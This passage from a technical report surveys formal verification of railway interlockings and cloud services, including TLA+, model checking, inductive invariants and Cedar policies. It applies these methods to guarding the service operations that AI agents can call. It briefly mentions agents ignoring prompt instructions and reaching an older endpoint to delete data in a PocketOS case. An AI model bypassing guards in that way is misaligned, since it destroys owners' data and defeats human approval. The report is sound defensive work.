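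A thesis by Grasso, one of the paper's four authors, reports how large a control table NuSMV and Spin could check. The experiments represented each table as a set of Boolean equations, which each compute one true-or-false value from others. A program generated random tables of different sizes, with properties chosen to be true because a checker has to search every state to confirm a true property. On a computer with 4 GB of memory and a limit of 36 hours, NuSMV could check about 70 equations, or 60 to 65 when there was one input for every two equations. Spin could check about 80 equations with 20 inputs, and about 100 with 60 inputs when using a memory-saving optimisation. A medium-sized interlocking normally has hundreds of equations.

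These limits apply to equations that all depend on one another. If distant parts of a station hardly interact, engineers can separate their equations and check a much larger system piece by piece. In *Optimising Ordering Strategies for Symbolic Model Checking of Railway Interlockings*, Winter (2012) also objects that the comparison ignored ways to speed up symbolic checking.

Winter's own results support the objection. NuSMV stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, whose size depends heavily on the order of their variables. Winter ordered the variables by their position along the track, because a signal's behaviour depends mainly on nearby equipment, and ordered the model's rules similarly. This reduced the checking time for a layout with 29 routes from 9,620 seconds to 152. A layout with 41 routes, which NuSMV could not check with its standard settings, took between 8 and 9.5 hours.

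### Dividing a station with contracts

The Belgian researchers Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, wrote a program that translates the interlocking's own configuration data into a NuSMV model. Engineers had been preparing and testing this data by hand. Busard and colleagues say that such tests easily reveal a missing condition on one route, but that mistakes involving several simultaneous requests are much harder to find.

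They built the train model from a separate description of the tracks. If the interlocking and the train model had come from the same data, a wrong connection in that data would have appeared in both, and the check might have passed. They wrote the properties by hand from the track plan for the same reason.

The researchers' example was Namêche, a small station with 14 routes and 7 points. NuSMV checked 132 invariants in less than 15 minutes. Checking seven other temporal formulas took about 100 hours, which a custom algorithm reduced to 10. When the researchers put a wrong locking variable into the data, the checker found that points could move under a train.

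Larger stations needed a different approach. Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of railway interlocking*, studied Braine-l'Alleud, a station with 32 routes. NuSMV's standard method had not finished after a day, so they divided the station into left and right halves that meet at the platforms. The danger at the boundary is that a train from each half is routed to the same platform.

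To prevent this, the interlocking has two direction locks for each platform, A for trains from the left and B for trains from the right. Each half must satisfy a contract, which is a promise about its behaviour towards the other. For platform 101 the contracts are:

- left signal green ⇒ A locked and B free
- right signal green ⇒ B locked and A free

If both signals were green, lock A would have to be both locked and free, which is impossible. The checker therefore only needs to confirm that each half satisfies its contract and that the two contracts together rule out the conflict. This took 28 seconds for four pairs of contracts, compared with 1,242 seconds for the undivided station. Collisions inside one half don't involve the other, so the researchers checked for them separately.

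One version of IC3, a newer algorithm, checked ten invariants on the full, undivided model of Braine-l'Alleud station in 80 seconds. IC3 searches for an inductive invariant instead of building the complete set of reachable states. The limits that Ferrari and colleagues found in 2011 therefore reflect the algorithms and computers they used as well as the size of stations.

Limbrée and Pecheur (2019), in *A Framework for the Formal Verification of Networks of Railway Interlockings*, automated the division. Their program puts two routes in the same part if they share equipment such as points or a track circuit. Where parts meet, it chooses a contract from a catalogue of five types. They applied it to the station of Ath, which has 150 routes under three interlockings. A check of one whole interlocking, with 68 routes, had not finished after three days. They divided that interlocking into groups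 of 22 and 46 routes and proved that no collision was possible anywhere in the station. The contracts took minutes to check, but ruling out collisions inside each of the four resulting parts took between 9 and 43 hours. The program found no way to divide another interlocking, which has 34 routes.

The Danish and Italian researchers Haxthausen, Fantechi and Gori (2023) use a method without contracts in *Decomposing the Verification of Interlocking Systems*. They cut the track plan itself and add an entry and an exit signal at each cut. An earlier paper by the group proves that, if the cuts follow certain rules, the whole is safe when the parts are safe. Cutting reduced verification time from about four hours to one and a half for a Danish line with 179 routes, and from almost eight hours to under three minutes for an invented tramway with 62 routes. Haxthausen and colleagues found the largest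 savings where many routes can be in use at once without conflict, because the model of the whole network contains every combination of their movements. Fantechi, Gori and colleagues (2022) compare this method with the Belgian one in *Compositional Verification of Railway Interlockings* and conclude that the two are essentially equivalent.

Neither method works if distant equipment has to act together. Flank protection, for example, requires points outside a route to be set so that no stray vehicle can run into the route from the side. The original Danish-Italian rules excluded flank protection, and a paper in the RSSRail programme extends them to allow it.

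### The volume's rules as a control table

The rules for deleting a volume fit the same format. This table describes a service whose operations take time and which keeps a record of those in progress:

| Operation | Volume must be | Versions that must match | Must not be in progress | Held until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write | live | none | write, snapshot, delete | the service has stored the data |
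| Snapshot | live | none | write, snapshot, delete | the copy is complete |
| Approve | live or deleted | the version the human saw and the newest snapshot | none | (a single step) |
| Delete | live | the approved version and the latest version | write, snapshot, delete | the erasure is complete |

The condition that the volume is live corresponds to "tracks clear", and the matching versions correspond to the positions of points. Operations in progress are like conflicting routes, and the last column is like route holding. The service tests a whole row and locks the volume in one atomic step, as the interlocking locks a route before a train runs over it.

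The table can also hide a mistake the way Helensvale's did. Suppose someone forgets to list "delete" in the row for writes. If the service changes the volume's status only after the erasure, an agent can write version 8 during the erasure and lose it. A model checker would find essentially the same five-step trace as in the first version of the specification. But if the service changes the status when the erasure begins, the second column already rules out the write. The check then passes despite the missing entry, and the data will be at risk if a programmer later moves the status change to the end.

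An owner can look for such hidden gaps by removing one entry at a time and rerunning the checker. If nothing fails, either another entry gives the same protection or the model leaves out the situation the entry is meant to cover.

A table also makes the rules easier to review. A storage engineer who has never seen TLA+ can notice that snapshots conflict with deletions but approvals don't, and ask why. A generic rule like `Guard(r)` can then turn the table into a model. Celebi and Kaymakci similarly describe interlocking software as having a general part that needs certification only once and a specific part that engineers derive from each station's table.

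### What carries over to agent interfaces

A station's layout rarely changes, so engineers can accept a check that takes 43 hours. The operations on a volume stay fixed only until the next release, and a later code change introduced the DynamoDB race. A check on software therefore has to be quick and automatic enough to repeat whenever the rules change.

An agent service also keeps creating new volumes and orders, whereas a station's tracks stay the same during the day. This causes little difficulty if each volume's guard depends only on that volume, because one check then covers every volume. A spending limit across a whole account is harder to check because, like flank protection, it links things that are otherwise separate. Checking one order alone can't show whether the total stays within the limit.

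Railways also share a notation. According to Winter, a control table serves as an agreement between the railway administration and the train operators, a specification for the interlocking's designers and a basis for tests. Agent interfaces have only part of such a shared notation. An MCP tool list gives each operation's name and arguments in a standard form, but MCP has no standard field for the state an operation requires or the operations it conflicts with. The owner of a service can write a table like the one above, but people and programs elsewhere won't necessarily be able to interpret it.

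The railways' agreed safety principles will be the hardest advantage to reproduce for agent services. Every railway wants to prevent collisions and derailments, so Eriksson can write one safety condition for routes and apply it to any track plan. Agent services share a few general rules, such as not acting on an outdated version and not performing the same request twice. But whether a deletion needs human approval, or whether an order may have two refunds, depends on the business. The checker tests only whether the service follows the owner's rules, so it won't detect a wrong rule.

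The assumption that trains stop at red is more reliable when applied to agents. A signal can't physically stop a train, so a railway depends on the driver to obey it. The railway also provides overlaps, which are stretches of track beyond signals that serve as buffers if a train passes a red signal. Winter's first model could not detect a missing overlap because its trains never passed a red signal. An agent is in the signaller's position rather than the driver's. It can only request an operation, which the service carries out, so a refusal prevents the operation whether or not the agent accepts it.

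Safety again depends on obedience wherever an agent can act without passing through the guard. A prompt instruction not to delete live data is like a red signal, because the agent can ignore it. So is a label that marks a tool as destructive, if the client is free to disregard it. A railway engineer would ask what happens if a train passes the signal, and a service's owner needs to ask what an agent could do with every other credential and endpoint it can reach, such as the older endpoint in the PocketOS case. The 48-hour delay that the hosting company added after that case acts as an overlap, the stretch of track kept clear beyond a signal in case a train fails to stop in time.

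Railways also have few movements at once. At Namêche, no more than three routes can be set together. Winter models only two trains, arguing that any collision involves two and that extra trains mostly get in each other's way. The railway's engineers agreed, but the argument doesn't carry over to software in general. For example, a service might allow at most ten open deletions per account. If each caller can have only one open deletion, it takes eleven callers to exceed the limit, so a check with two callers would pass even if the service never enforced it.

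## Proving a rule for any number of callers

TLC checks a specification for one set of agents at a time. If it finds no fault with three agents, the rule holds for three, but that doesn't prove it holds for three thousand. With the limit of ten open deletions per account, for example, the fault appears only with the eleventh caller. Checking larger sets can't prove the rule for every number of agents, because there is always a larger set left to check.

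### Why no general procedure exists

No tool can decide, for every service and rule, whether the rule holds no matter how many callers there are. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved this in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, and it is true even if the system has finitely many states for each number of callers.

No tool can decide in general whether a rule holds for every number of callers, because callers can serve as memory. Suppose n callers run a computer program together, each holding one cell of its memory. For a given n there are finitely many states, so TLC could in principle check them all. A program that finishes uses a limited number of cells, so it will finish in every system with at least that many callers. This means the rule "the program never finishes" holds for every n exactly when the program runs forever. Deciding whether the rule holds for every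 n would therefore mean deciding whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

No single procedure works for all systems, but some may work for restricted kinds. Roupin (2026), in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, studies systems with any number of identical processes that share counters. Each process can raise a counter, lower it if it is above zero, or test whether it is zero. No procedure can always decide whether, for some number of processes, one of them can reach a given state. If there is only one counter, or if processes cannot test for zero, a procedure can decide this in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size.

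A counter without zero tests works like a semaphore, a common device for limiting how many callers do something at once. A caller lowers the counter to enter, waits if it is at zero, and raises it on leaving. But Roupin's fast method works only if counters start at zero, and a limit of ten open deletions would need a counter that starts at ten. Even a starting value of one makes the problem harder, because the first process to lower the counter can act differently from the others.

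Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin (2026), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, study algorithms in which each process may also go through an unlimited number of rounds. Checking a rule for every number of processes is undecidable for these algorithms, even when the rule is simple. However, they translate the problem exactly into systems with a finite number of counters, so tools for those systems can be tried on it.

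### Cutoffs and small cases

Some kinds of system have a cutoff, meaning that if a rule holds for every number of participants up to the cutoff, it also holds for every larger number. A model checker can then determine whether the rule holds for all sizes by checking a few small ones.

The first, faulty version of the volume has a cutoff of one agent for `NoLoss`. Suppose a run with many agents loses data, and let A be the agent that makes the first deletion. Nobody can write or take a snapshot after that, so the data is already lost and the rest of the run can be ignored. The other agents' checks changed only their own entries in `pc`, so removing those checks leaves every remaining step possible, and the shortened run loses the same data with A alone. Therefore, if the service were safe with one agent, it would be safe with any number. The limit of ten open deletions, by contrast, cannot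 have a cutoff below eleven.

Researchers have proved cutoffs for several kinds of system. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) credits Emerson and Namjoshi with early results for processes arranged in a ring, and Kaiser and colleagues with an extension to programs that create new threads as they run. It adds a cutoff for programs that convert one software model into another, which turns a solver's bounded check into a complete proof. *Techniques for modelling and verifying railway interlockings*, by James et al., describes a counterpart for railways called finitisation, in which a limited number of trains is enough to prove safety for an unlimited number. But each cutoff needs its own proof, and *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes verification for all sizes as out of reach for "all but the simplest models".

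Without a cutoff, most users of model checkers assume that any fault will show up in a small case. This assumption has usually held for faults in which one caller's step lands between two steps of another, such as the loss in the volume or the DynamoDB race. It is unreliable for a rule that contains a number, such as a limit of ten. The modeller can make the limit a constant, set it to two and check with three callers, which would expose a service that fails to enforce it. This still assumes that the service handles a limit of ten the same way as a limit of two.

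### An invariant that every step preserves

A proof by induction avoids listing the reachable states. It needs an inductive invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Each step must preserve the statement from every state in which the statement is true, including states that the service can never reach, because the proof does not determine which states are reachable.

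In the repaired volume, `Delete(a)` is one atomic step that requires a live volume and `appr = ver`. `NoLoss`, the rule that a deleted volume has `snap = ver`, is true in every reachable state. It isn't inductive, however, as this state shows:

| | `status` | `ver` | `snap` | `appr` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | live | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After `Delete(a)` | deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 |

`NoLoss` holds in the first row because the volume is still live. The guard on deletion passes because `appr` equals `ver`. After the step, the volume is gone and no snapshot holds version 1. This can't happen in the real service, because a human can approve only what a snapshot holds, but `NoLoss` alone doesn't contain that fact. The proof needs a lemma that does:

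```
Order == /\ snap <= ver
         /\ appr <= snap

Inv == NoLoss /\ Order
```

Both lines come from `TypeOK`: no snapshot is newer than the latest version, and any approval has a snapshot at least as recent. `Order` is false in the troublesome state, where `appr` is 1 and `snap` is 0, so the proof no longer has to consider it. What remains is to check the starting state and each action:

| Step | Why `NoLoss` holds afterwards | Why `Order` holds afterwards |
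| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | The volume is live | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 1 |
| `Write` | The volume is still live | `ver` goes up and the other two stay the same |
| `Snapshot` | The volume is still live | `snap` becomes equal to `ver`, and `appr` was already no greater than `ver` |
| `Approve` | `status`, `ver` and `snap` don't change | `appr` becomes equal to `snap` |
| `Delete(a)` | The guard gives `appr = ver`, and `snap` lies between the two, so `snap = ver` | None of the three numbers changes |

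A stuttering step changes nothing, so it also preserves `Inv`. `Inv` is therefore true at the start and after any number of steps, and so is `NoLoss`, which is part of `Inv`.

The proof does not depend on the number of agents. The name `a` appears in the last row only as a label for whichever agent made the call, so the reasoning is the same however many members `Agents` has. The induction also covers every version number, whereas TLC's search of the repaired service stopped at version 3.

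Proving the rule about human consent, that a deleted volume has `appr = ver`, now takes only two more checks. The guard on `Delete(a)` ensures that the rule holds at deletion. `Approve` can still happen after a deletion and copies `snap` into `appr`, but `NoLoss` guarantees that `snap` then equals `ver`, so the rule still holds.

A solver can do this checking by looking for a solution to one formula:

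Inv(s0) ∧ Next(s0, s1) ∧ ¬Inv(s1)

Unlike Apalache's bounded formula, this one always covers a single step, and if it has no solution, every step preserves `Inv`.

### Callers that the service has to remember

The repaired volume is an easy case because it stores nothing about individual agents. The faulty version does, in `pc`, and a proof about it needs a statement about every agent:

```
Fresh == \A a \in Agents :
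           (pc[a] = "checked") => (appr = ver)
```

If `Fresh` were an invariant, an agent that had passed the check could delete safely. `Write` breaks it because it can raise `ver` while some agent is still marked as checked. The failed proof points to the same step as TLC's counterexample.

A different repair keeps `Check` and `Delete` separate and blocks `Write` while any agent is marked as checked, which amounts to a lock. This makes `Fresh` and `Inv` together inductive. After a write, no agent is marked. A snapshot changes neither `appr` nor `ver`. If some agent is marked when a human approves, all three numbers are already equal, so the approval changes nothing. `Check(a)` tests `appr = ver` before marking `a`, and `Delete(a)` only removes a mark. The proof needs only the acting agent and one arbitrary other agent. Because the other agent is arbitrary, the result holds for any number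 of agents.

The limit of ten open deletions, which no check with ten callers could test, is even simpler to prove. Suppose the service keeps a counter, starts a deletion only if the counter is below ten, and raises the counter in the same atomic step. Then no step can take the counter from ten to eleven. The proof must also show that the counter equals the number of open deletions, which holds if every start adds one and every finish subtracts one.

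### Bounded checking combined with induction

Finding the lemma is usually the hard part. K-induction can reduce the number of lemmas needed by assuming that the rule has held for k consecutive states instead of one. The first half of the proof is a bounded check that the rule holds in the first k states of every run. The second half shows that if the rule holds in any k consecutive, distinct states, it also holds in the next. The longer history can exclude some unreachable states, because often no sequence of k distinct states that satisfy the rule leads to them.

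Using k-induction, which assumes the rule holds in k consecutive states, doesn't help with the volume. If a live volume starts with `ver` at 1, `snap` at 0 and `appr` at k, then `ver` equals `appr` after k − 1 writes, and a deletion then loses the data. `NoLoss` held in all k states before the deletion, so the inductive step fails however large k is. The proof still needs the lemma, because nothing else excludes that starting state.

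Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska (2017) had the same problem with Denmark's new interlockings in *Formal modelling and verification of interlocking systems featuring sequential release*. With the safety rules alone, their checker reported collisions that started from impossible states. In some of these, the rear of a train stood on one section while the next section was empty, so the train had no front. Raising k made the check impractically slow even for small networks, so they added lemmas. One lemma requires every train inside the area to have a head and a tail with no gap between them. With the lemmas added, ordinary induction with k = 1 succeeded.

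Their largest case was a 55-kilometre line with eight stations and 179 routes. The model has roughly 10^651 possible states, and the proof took about five and a half hours and 23 GB of memory. The checker usually found errors deliberately added to the models quickly, although a few took a long time. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the companies Systerel and Prover Technology have built the combination of bounded checking and induction into commercial tools for interlockings.

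### SafeCap on British interlockings

British engineers have used inductive invariants on working railways through SafeCap, a tool for the Solid State Interlocking, which is the most common computer-based interlocking on the country's main lines. Each site has its own program, which the interlocking runs in a loop to read the state of the equipment, compute responses and send commands. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes how SafeCap translates the computing stage into a large number of simple state updates and checks each against a set of safety invariants. One invariant is that the program commands points to move only after confirming that the track over them is clear.

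For every invariant and every update, SafeCap tries to prove that if the invariant held before the update, it holds afterwards. With about 50 invariants and 10,000 updates, that makes 500,000 small proofs. The same program has around 2^2,000 potentially reachable states, a number with more than 600 digits. Adding equipment multiplies the states but only adds to the list of proofs. These are the three projects for which Iliasov and colleagues give running times on a 16-core PC, all with 55 invariants:

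| Project | Routes | State updates | Time | Peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 140 | 11,078 | 37 seconds | 42 GB |
| Y | 64 | 4,462 | 3 seconds | 4 GB |
| Z | 190 | 112,560 | 265 seconds | 67 GB |

SafeCap's time differs from the 43 hours needed for one part of the Belgian station of Ath partly because the tools prove different things. The Belgian researchers ruled out collisions between modelled trains, while SafeCap checks that the program follows signalling principles taken from railway standards. Iliasov and colleagues call a strict proof that no accident can happen "almost hopeless", since drivers misjudge their braking and some trains have to share a platform. They rely on long experience for the claim that the principles keep trains safe, and SafeCap would not detect a wrong or missing principle.

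By 2022 the team had checked 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 in commercial projects. In the trials, SafeCap consistently found errors that were already known, some of them planted, in minutes instead of the weeks that manual checking would take. Its findings fell into four groups:

- **Errors:** straightforward mistakes that someone had to correct.
- **Vulnerabilities:** violations that can't occur in practice because of other properties of the program, but that a change to seemingly unrelated data could make possible.
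- **Intentional violations:** exceptions that the railway wants, such as letting one train couple to another.
- **False positives:** reported violations where none exists.

Fewer than one in 10,000 provable statements go unproved and cause a false alarm, but among 500,000 statements that still allows for up to 50 false alarms. An experienced signalling engineer has to sort the findings, and a specialist in formal methods sometimes has to adjust the proof methods for a project.

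A vulnerability has the same structure as the impossible state of the volume, with `appr` at 1 and `snap` at 0. An update from that state would break the rule, but a fact established elsewhere prevents this. Interlockings rely on such facts partly because processing power was once scarce, so their programs test some conditions and infer others. For instance, where several sets of points move together, the program may test only that the last section of route locking them is free. It infers that the earlier sections are free because the interlocking always frees them first, so changing that order would make the inference unsound.

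The guard on deleting the volume takes a similar shortcut by not checking `snap` and relying on `Approve` to copy it. Suppose a programmer who has never read the deletion code lets humans approve the latest version directly, so that `Approve` copies `ver` instead. The service would then delete volumes that have no snapshot, even though the guard hasn't changed. Adding `snap = ver` to the guard would prevent this and make `NoLoss` inductive without any lemma, because the deletion step would check everything the rule requires. The test is redundant today, but it adds only one comparison. A failed induction is a good way to find where such a test is worth adding, even when the current service is safe.

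In 2022, SafeCap supplemented manual checks and tests rather than replacing them. Replacing them requires evidence that SafeCap itself is sound. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) provides part of that evidence. It uses Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to define the meaning of the signalling programs, track plans and safety principles, and to justify the list of statements that SafeCap must prove for each interlocking.

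The tool's use has also grown. *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has formal approval for the UK railway and has been used in "a large number" of commercial projects, and *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) mentions "a substantial number" of live projects. The 2025 paper is mostly about keeping track of what has been proved. Standards differ between railways and change over time, so the team now groups its invariants into named sets, called dialects, to avoid accidentally leaving out a requirement.

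### One proof for every legal configuration

SafeCap proves the rules again for each site, but *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2026) uses the program prover Dafny to prove them once for a whole family of control systems. The proof covers any number of components connected in any permitted way. An engineer installing a particular system then only has to check that its layout meets the stated constraints.

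A small example is a robot controller with any number of sensors on its left and right. Each controller must have at least one sensor on each side, and no sensor may belong to both sides or to two controllers. The rule is that the controller never steers left while a left-hand sensor detects an obstacle. An earlier study of the robot used a fixed number of sensors, but Cimatti and colleagues proved the rule for any number. The rule wasn't inductive, so they first strengthened it by hand, and the proof then took 18 seconds.

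These systems are easier to verify than a web service because a scheduler controls when each component runs. It works through a cycle of phases, running the components in each phase one at a time, in any order, without interruption. Outside inputs change only between cycles, and the rules have to hold only at the end of a cycle. The order can affect the result because a component can change another's data. But a component's intermediate states are never visible, so it is enough to prove that running any single component preserves the invariant. Induction on the number of components that have already run extends this to the whole phase, for any order and any number of components.

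With free concurrency, another caller can act between any two steps, so the invariant must also hold at every point where a call is partly finished. This requires extra statements, such as `Fresh`. Under Cimatti and colleagues' scheduler, even the faulty volume would be safe if one component did the check and the deletion in a single turn, because no write could come between them.

The main industrial case was a system from the Italian railway operator RFI that determines when maintenance workers may go onto the line. Cimatti and colleagues proved 25 safety properties for every legal configuration. All but four were already inductive, and they extended those four by hand. They also proved that the second railway system, which controls signals, has the correct signal colours at the end of each cycle.

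| Proof | Time, older method | Time, newer method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker protection, all 25 properties | 16,708 seconds | 497 seconds |
| Worker protection, slowest property | 2,224 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Signal control, one property | 13 seconds | 13 seconds |

The older method represents groups of components as lists and proves each property separately for every transition. The newer method uses sets and proves each property for a component's whole turn at once. It also simplifies statements about groups that the constraints limit to one member. These times exclude a separate check that each component's code behaves as described in its summary. With the newer method, that check took about 10 minutes for worker protection and 15 for signal control.

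The tool writes those summaries automatically, but people still have to supply any missing part of an invariant. Other researchers have begun to give that task to language models. The proofs cover safety but not liveness. They also apply only to the models, and Cimatti and colleagues leave for future work whether the C code generated from the same descriptions behaves the same way.

An agent service can get some of the scheduler's benefit by queueing all calls for one volume and finishing each before starting the next. Calls for different volumes can still run in parallel. Queueing works for operations that take milliseconds, but a refund that waits on another company's payment system would hold up every call behind it. The service therefore has to let other calls in during the wait, and the invariant then has to cover the half-finished refund.

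## What cloud providers have checked with these methods

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have used TLA+ and model checking since 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, report that seven teams had applied TLA+ to ten large systems. A revised version appeared in 2015 as *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. The 2014 version gives details for six specifications, some of them in PlusCal:

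| System | Part specified | Lines | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | Two faults, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | One fault, and another in the first proposed repair |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | Three faults |
| EBS (disk volumes) | Volume management | 102 | Three faults |
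| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | Greater confidence, but a liveness fault missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One fault, and an optimisation confirmed |

The engineers missed the liveness fault because they had checked only safety.

### What the early record shows

Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, had tested the code with simulated network faults, run it under heavy load for long periods and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification of the replication design in a couple of weeks. The TLC model checker, running on ten machines, found that the database could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest trace leading to the fault had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. Newcombe and colleagues report that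 AWS had seen combinations of events at least as complicated in practice.

Another engineer tried the method on an S3 algorithm with a known fault, which had surfaced only after months of testing. The engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the fault in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a repair, but TLC showed that the same problem could still occur in a different way, so they needed a stronger one.

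Newcombe and colleagues, who advocated the method, say that engineers at every level got useful results within two to three weeks. The first users, though, were mostly volunteers or people with a pressing problem. Newcombe and colleagues also judged that other techniques would have missed these faults, but nobody ran a comparison. The faults themselves are harder to dispute. In one case, two engineers wrote quite different specifications of the same algorithm and both found the same critical fault, which suggests that the result didn't depend on one person's skill.

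The paper also describes the method's limits. It finds errors in a system's logic, but the engineers knew of no practical way to predict a prolonged slowdown such as a retry storm. Engineers can specify a limit on response time in TLA+, but the underlying disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee one. Checking a design also didn't show that the code followed it.

The shortest specification covers disk volumes, which are also the closest case to this report's running example. In *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too*, Brooker describes the EBS software of about 2011, which had to reconcile what a customer had requested, such as deleting a volume, with the volume's actual state. It combined information from two storage servers, a client and the central control software. The code would work for months, and then a network failure would trigger many faults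 at once. The team removed many faults by spending a day drawing the states and permitted steps on a whiteboard, but Brooker wanted to know whether the steps always led to the intended state. He looked at two other tools before he came to TLA+.

### From TLA+ to P and code proofs

According to Brooker and Desai, many engineers struggled with TLA+ as more teams tried it, because it resembles mathematics. AWS has developed P as an alternative since 2019, because P uses communicating state machines, which match how engineers who build services from many small programs already think. Teams working on S3, EBS, DynamoDB, Aurora and EC2 have used P.

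A program that read a file from Amazon S3 just after writing it could once get the old contents. This delay can mislead an agent that is checking whether its action worked. To make every read after a successful write return the new data, Amazon had to change the protocol behind S3's index. The team modelled the new protocol in P and removed several design faults early.

Engineers have also used models to make software faster. Using P and TLA+, they modelled how the Aurora database commits a transaction across several machines, and found that they could reduce the communication from two network round trips to one and a half while keeping every safety property. A designer might hesitate to remove a message from such a protocol without a way to check the consequences in every order of events.

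Amazon also wanted proofs about code for some security boundaries. Firecracker runs customers' virtual machines, and its most complex interface with them is an emulated device, such as a disk or network card. Its team used Kani, a tool that reasons about Rust programs, to prove that key properties of this interface hold whatever the virtual machine does. The team behind Cedar, a language for writing permissions, wrote an implementation in Dafny and proved security properties of it. The production version is a separate Rust program, which the team tests by comparing its outputs with the Dafny version's.

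### Microsoft and Oracle

Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* collects accounts from other companies. A team at Microsoft Azure specified a shared data structure just to practise PlusCal. The code had passed a thorough review and days of stress tests, and the engineers were confident in it, but the model checker found a safety violation. Another Azure specification covered software that spreads DNS records, a kind of software that Amazon had not modelled before its October 2025 failure.

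Oracle's cloud division has used TLA+ since 2015 and has written hundreds of specifications for dozens of services. One covers a program that automates certain operations on hard drives. Oracle's engineers report that TLA+ found many subtle faults before they caused damage and that the program has lost no data. Lamport notes that companies rarely publish their specifications, so outsiders mostly have to rely on reports like this one.

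### What Cosmos DB's clients may observe

Microsoft's Cosmos DB is a database with copies, or replicas, in many parts of the world. *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) specifies the results its clients can see and omits almost everything about how the database produces them. The specification has 390 lines and took two person-months. A Cosmos DB engineer co-wrote it and corrected successive drafts.

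Its state has four variables:

- **`log`:** all writes stored anywhere in the database, in order.
- **`commitIndex`:** the position up to which a majority of replicas worldwide hold the writes, so that they survive a failure.
- **`readIndex`:** the position up to which every replica holds them.
- **`epoch`:** a counter that goes up when a failure may have lost data.

A replication step moves either position forward. A failure can cut off any part of the log beyond `commitIndex`. For each kind of read, a formula gives the set of results a client may receive. The model omits individual servers and network messages because it can represent their effects as different choices from these sets.

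Hackett and colleagues used TLC to check 14 safety and 10 liveness properties, exhaustively for logs of up to six writes and with random runs of up to 100 steps. They also checked that the new specification allows every behavior of an older, more detailed one.

The work exposed a mistake in the documentation for a setting called consistent prefix. It promised that a client would never see writes out of order, but this could happen with five replicas:

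1. A client writes A, which replicas 1, 2 and 3 store.
2. The client writes B, which replicas 1, 4 and 5 store.
3. The client reads from replica 5 and gets B.
4. The client reads again, this time from replica 2, and gets A.

A write succeeds once three of the five replicas accept it, and a read may go to any one of the five. For single reads and writes, the setting therefore guarantees no more than the database's weakest setting. Microsoft rewrote the setting's description. Hackett and colleagues also argued that a long list of rules about regions was largely redundant. Microsoft agreed for single operations but kept the list because transactions, which the model omits, behave differently.

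The specification also explained an Azure failure that affected thousands of subscriptions over 28 days. One server wrote the details of a task to Cosmos DB and sent a message telling a second server to start, but the second server sometimes couldn't find the task. The original investigation attributed the failure to slower communication after a change of region. The underlying cause was the database's use of session consistency, which guarantees that a client sees earlier writes only if it presents a token from the session that made them. The second server had no such token. This flaw existed before the change of region, but the change made the error frequent. Passing the token with the message removed the fault in the model.

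Two agents can repeat this mistake if one saves its notes and tells the other to continue. The second agent may find no notes and conclude that the work was never done. An interface that hands work between agents therefore needs to pass on whatever token or version number makes the first agent's writes visible.

The model also includes a behaviour that matters for retries, in which Cosmos DB may report that a write failed and still complete it. A client can then later read the value from its "failed" write.

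### Which callers the checks cover

Most of the software in this record communicates with other software from the same company. The DynamoDB model includes crashes, lost messages and operator actions, but the replicas otherwise follow the protocol that Amazon designed. Unlike a replica, an agent may invent a new request because its first one failed, so the volume's specification lets any agent attempt any call.

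The Cosmos DB specification is closer to a workflow interface specification because it describes the database from the outside. But it mainly covers which answers callers can receive, and includes little about which requests the database must refuse. The main example is that the database refuses new writes when too many earlier ones are still spreading to other replicas. Part of the consistency guarantee also depends on Microsoft's client library, which may query several replicas before returning an answer. An owner can't rely on a client library to enforce a rule against unsafe deletions, because an agent could bypass it.

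Firecracker's proofs cover an untrusted caller, since a customer's virtual machine may attempt anything. But they concern a low-level device and don't address business rules such as who must approve a deletion. Amazon now has a product for imposing such rules on agents.

### How Cedar judges an agent's call

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that checks each call from an agent to a tool against the owner's policies before passing it on. The agent's language model has no part in the decision, and AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. The gateway blocks every call by default and allows one only if some Cedar policy permits it and none forbids it.

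A policy can refer to the caller, the tool, the resource and the arguments of the call. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the English requirement is that only the user John may process refunds, and only for $500 or less. The printed policy tests whether the amount is below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The policy is consistent, so someone has to compare it with the English requirement to notice the difference.

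Amazon's analysis tool translates policies into formulas and looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or conflict with each other. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, an edit that adds a condition to an exception looks stricter, but the analysis shows that the new policy permits more orders.

The same approach can apply to individual operations within a script. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, an open-source system in which Cedar must authorise each operation a script performs on the host computer.

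### Why judging each call alone can't enforce an order

A Cedar policy gives identical requests the same answer, whatever has happened before, unless it uses the current time. This makes policies easy to analyse but unable to enforce a sequence.

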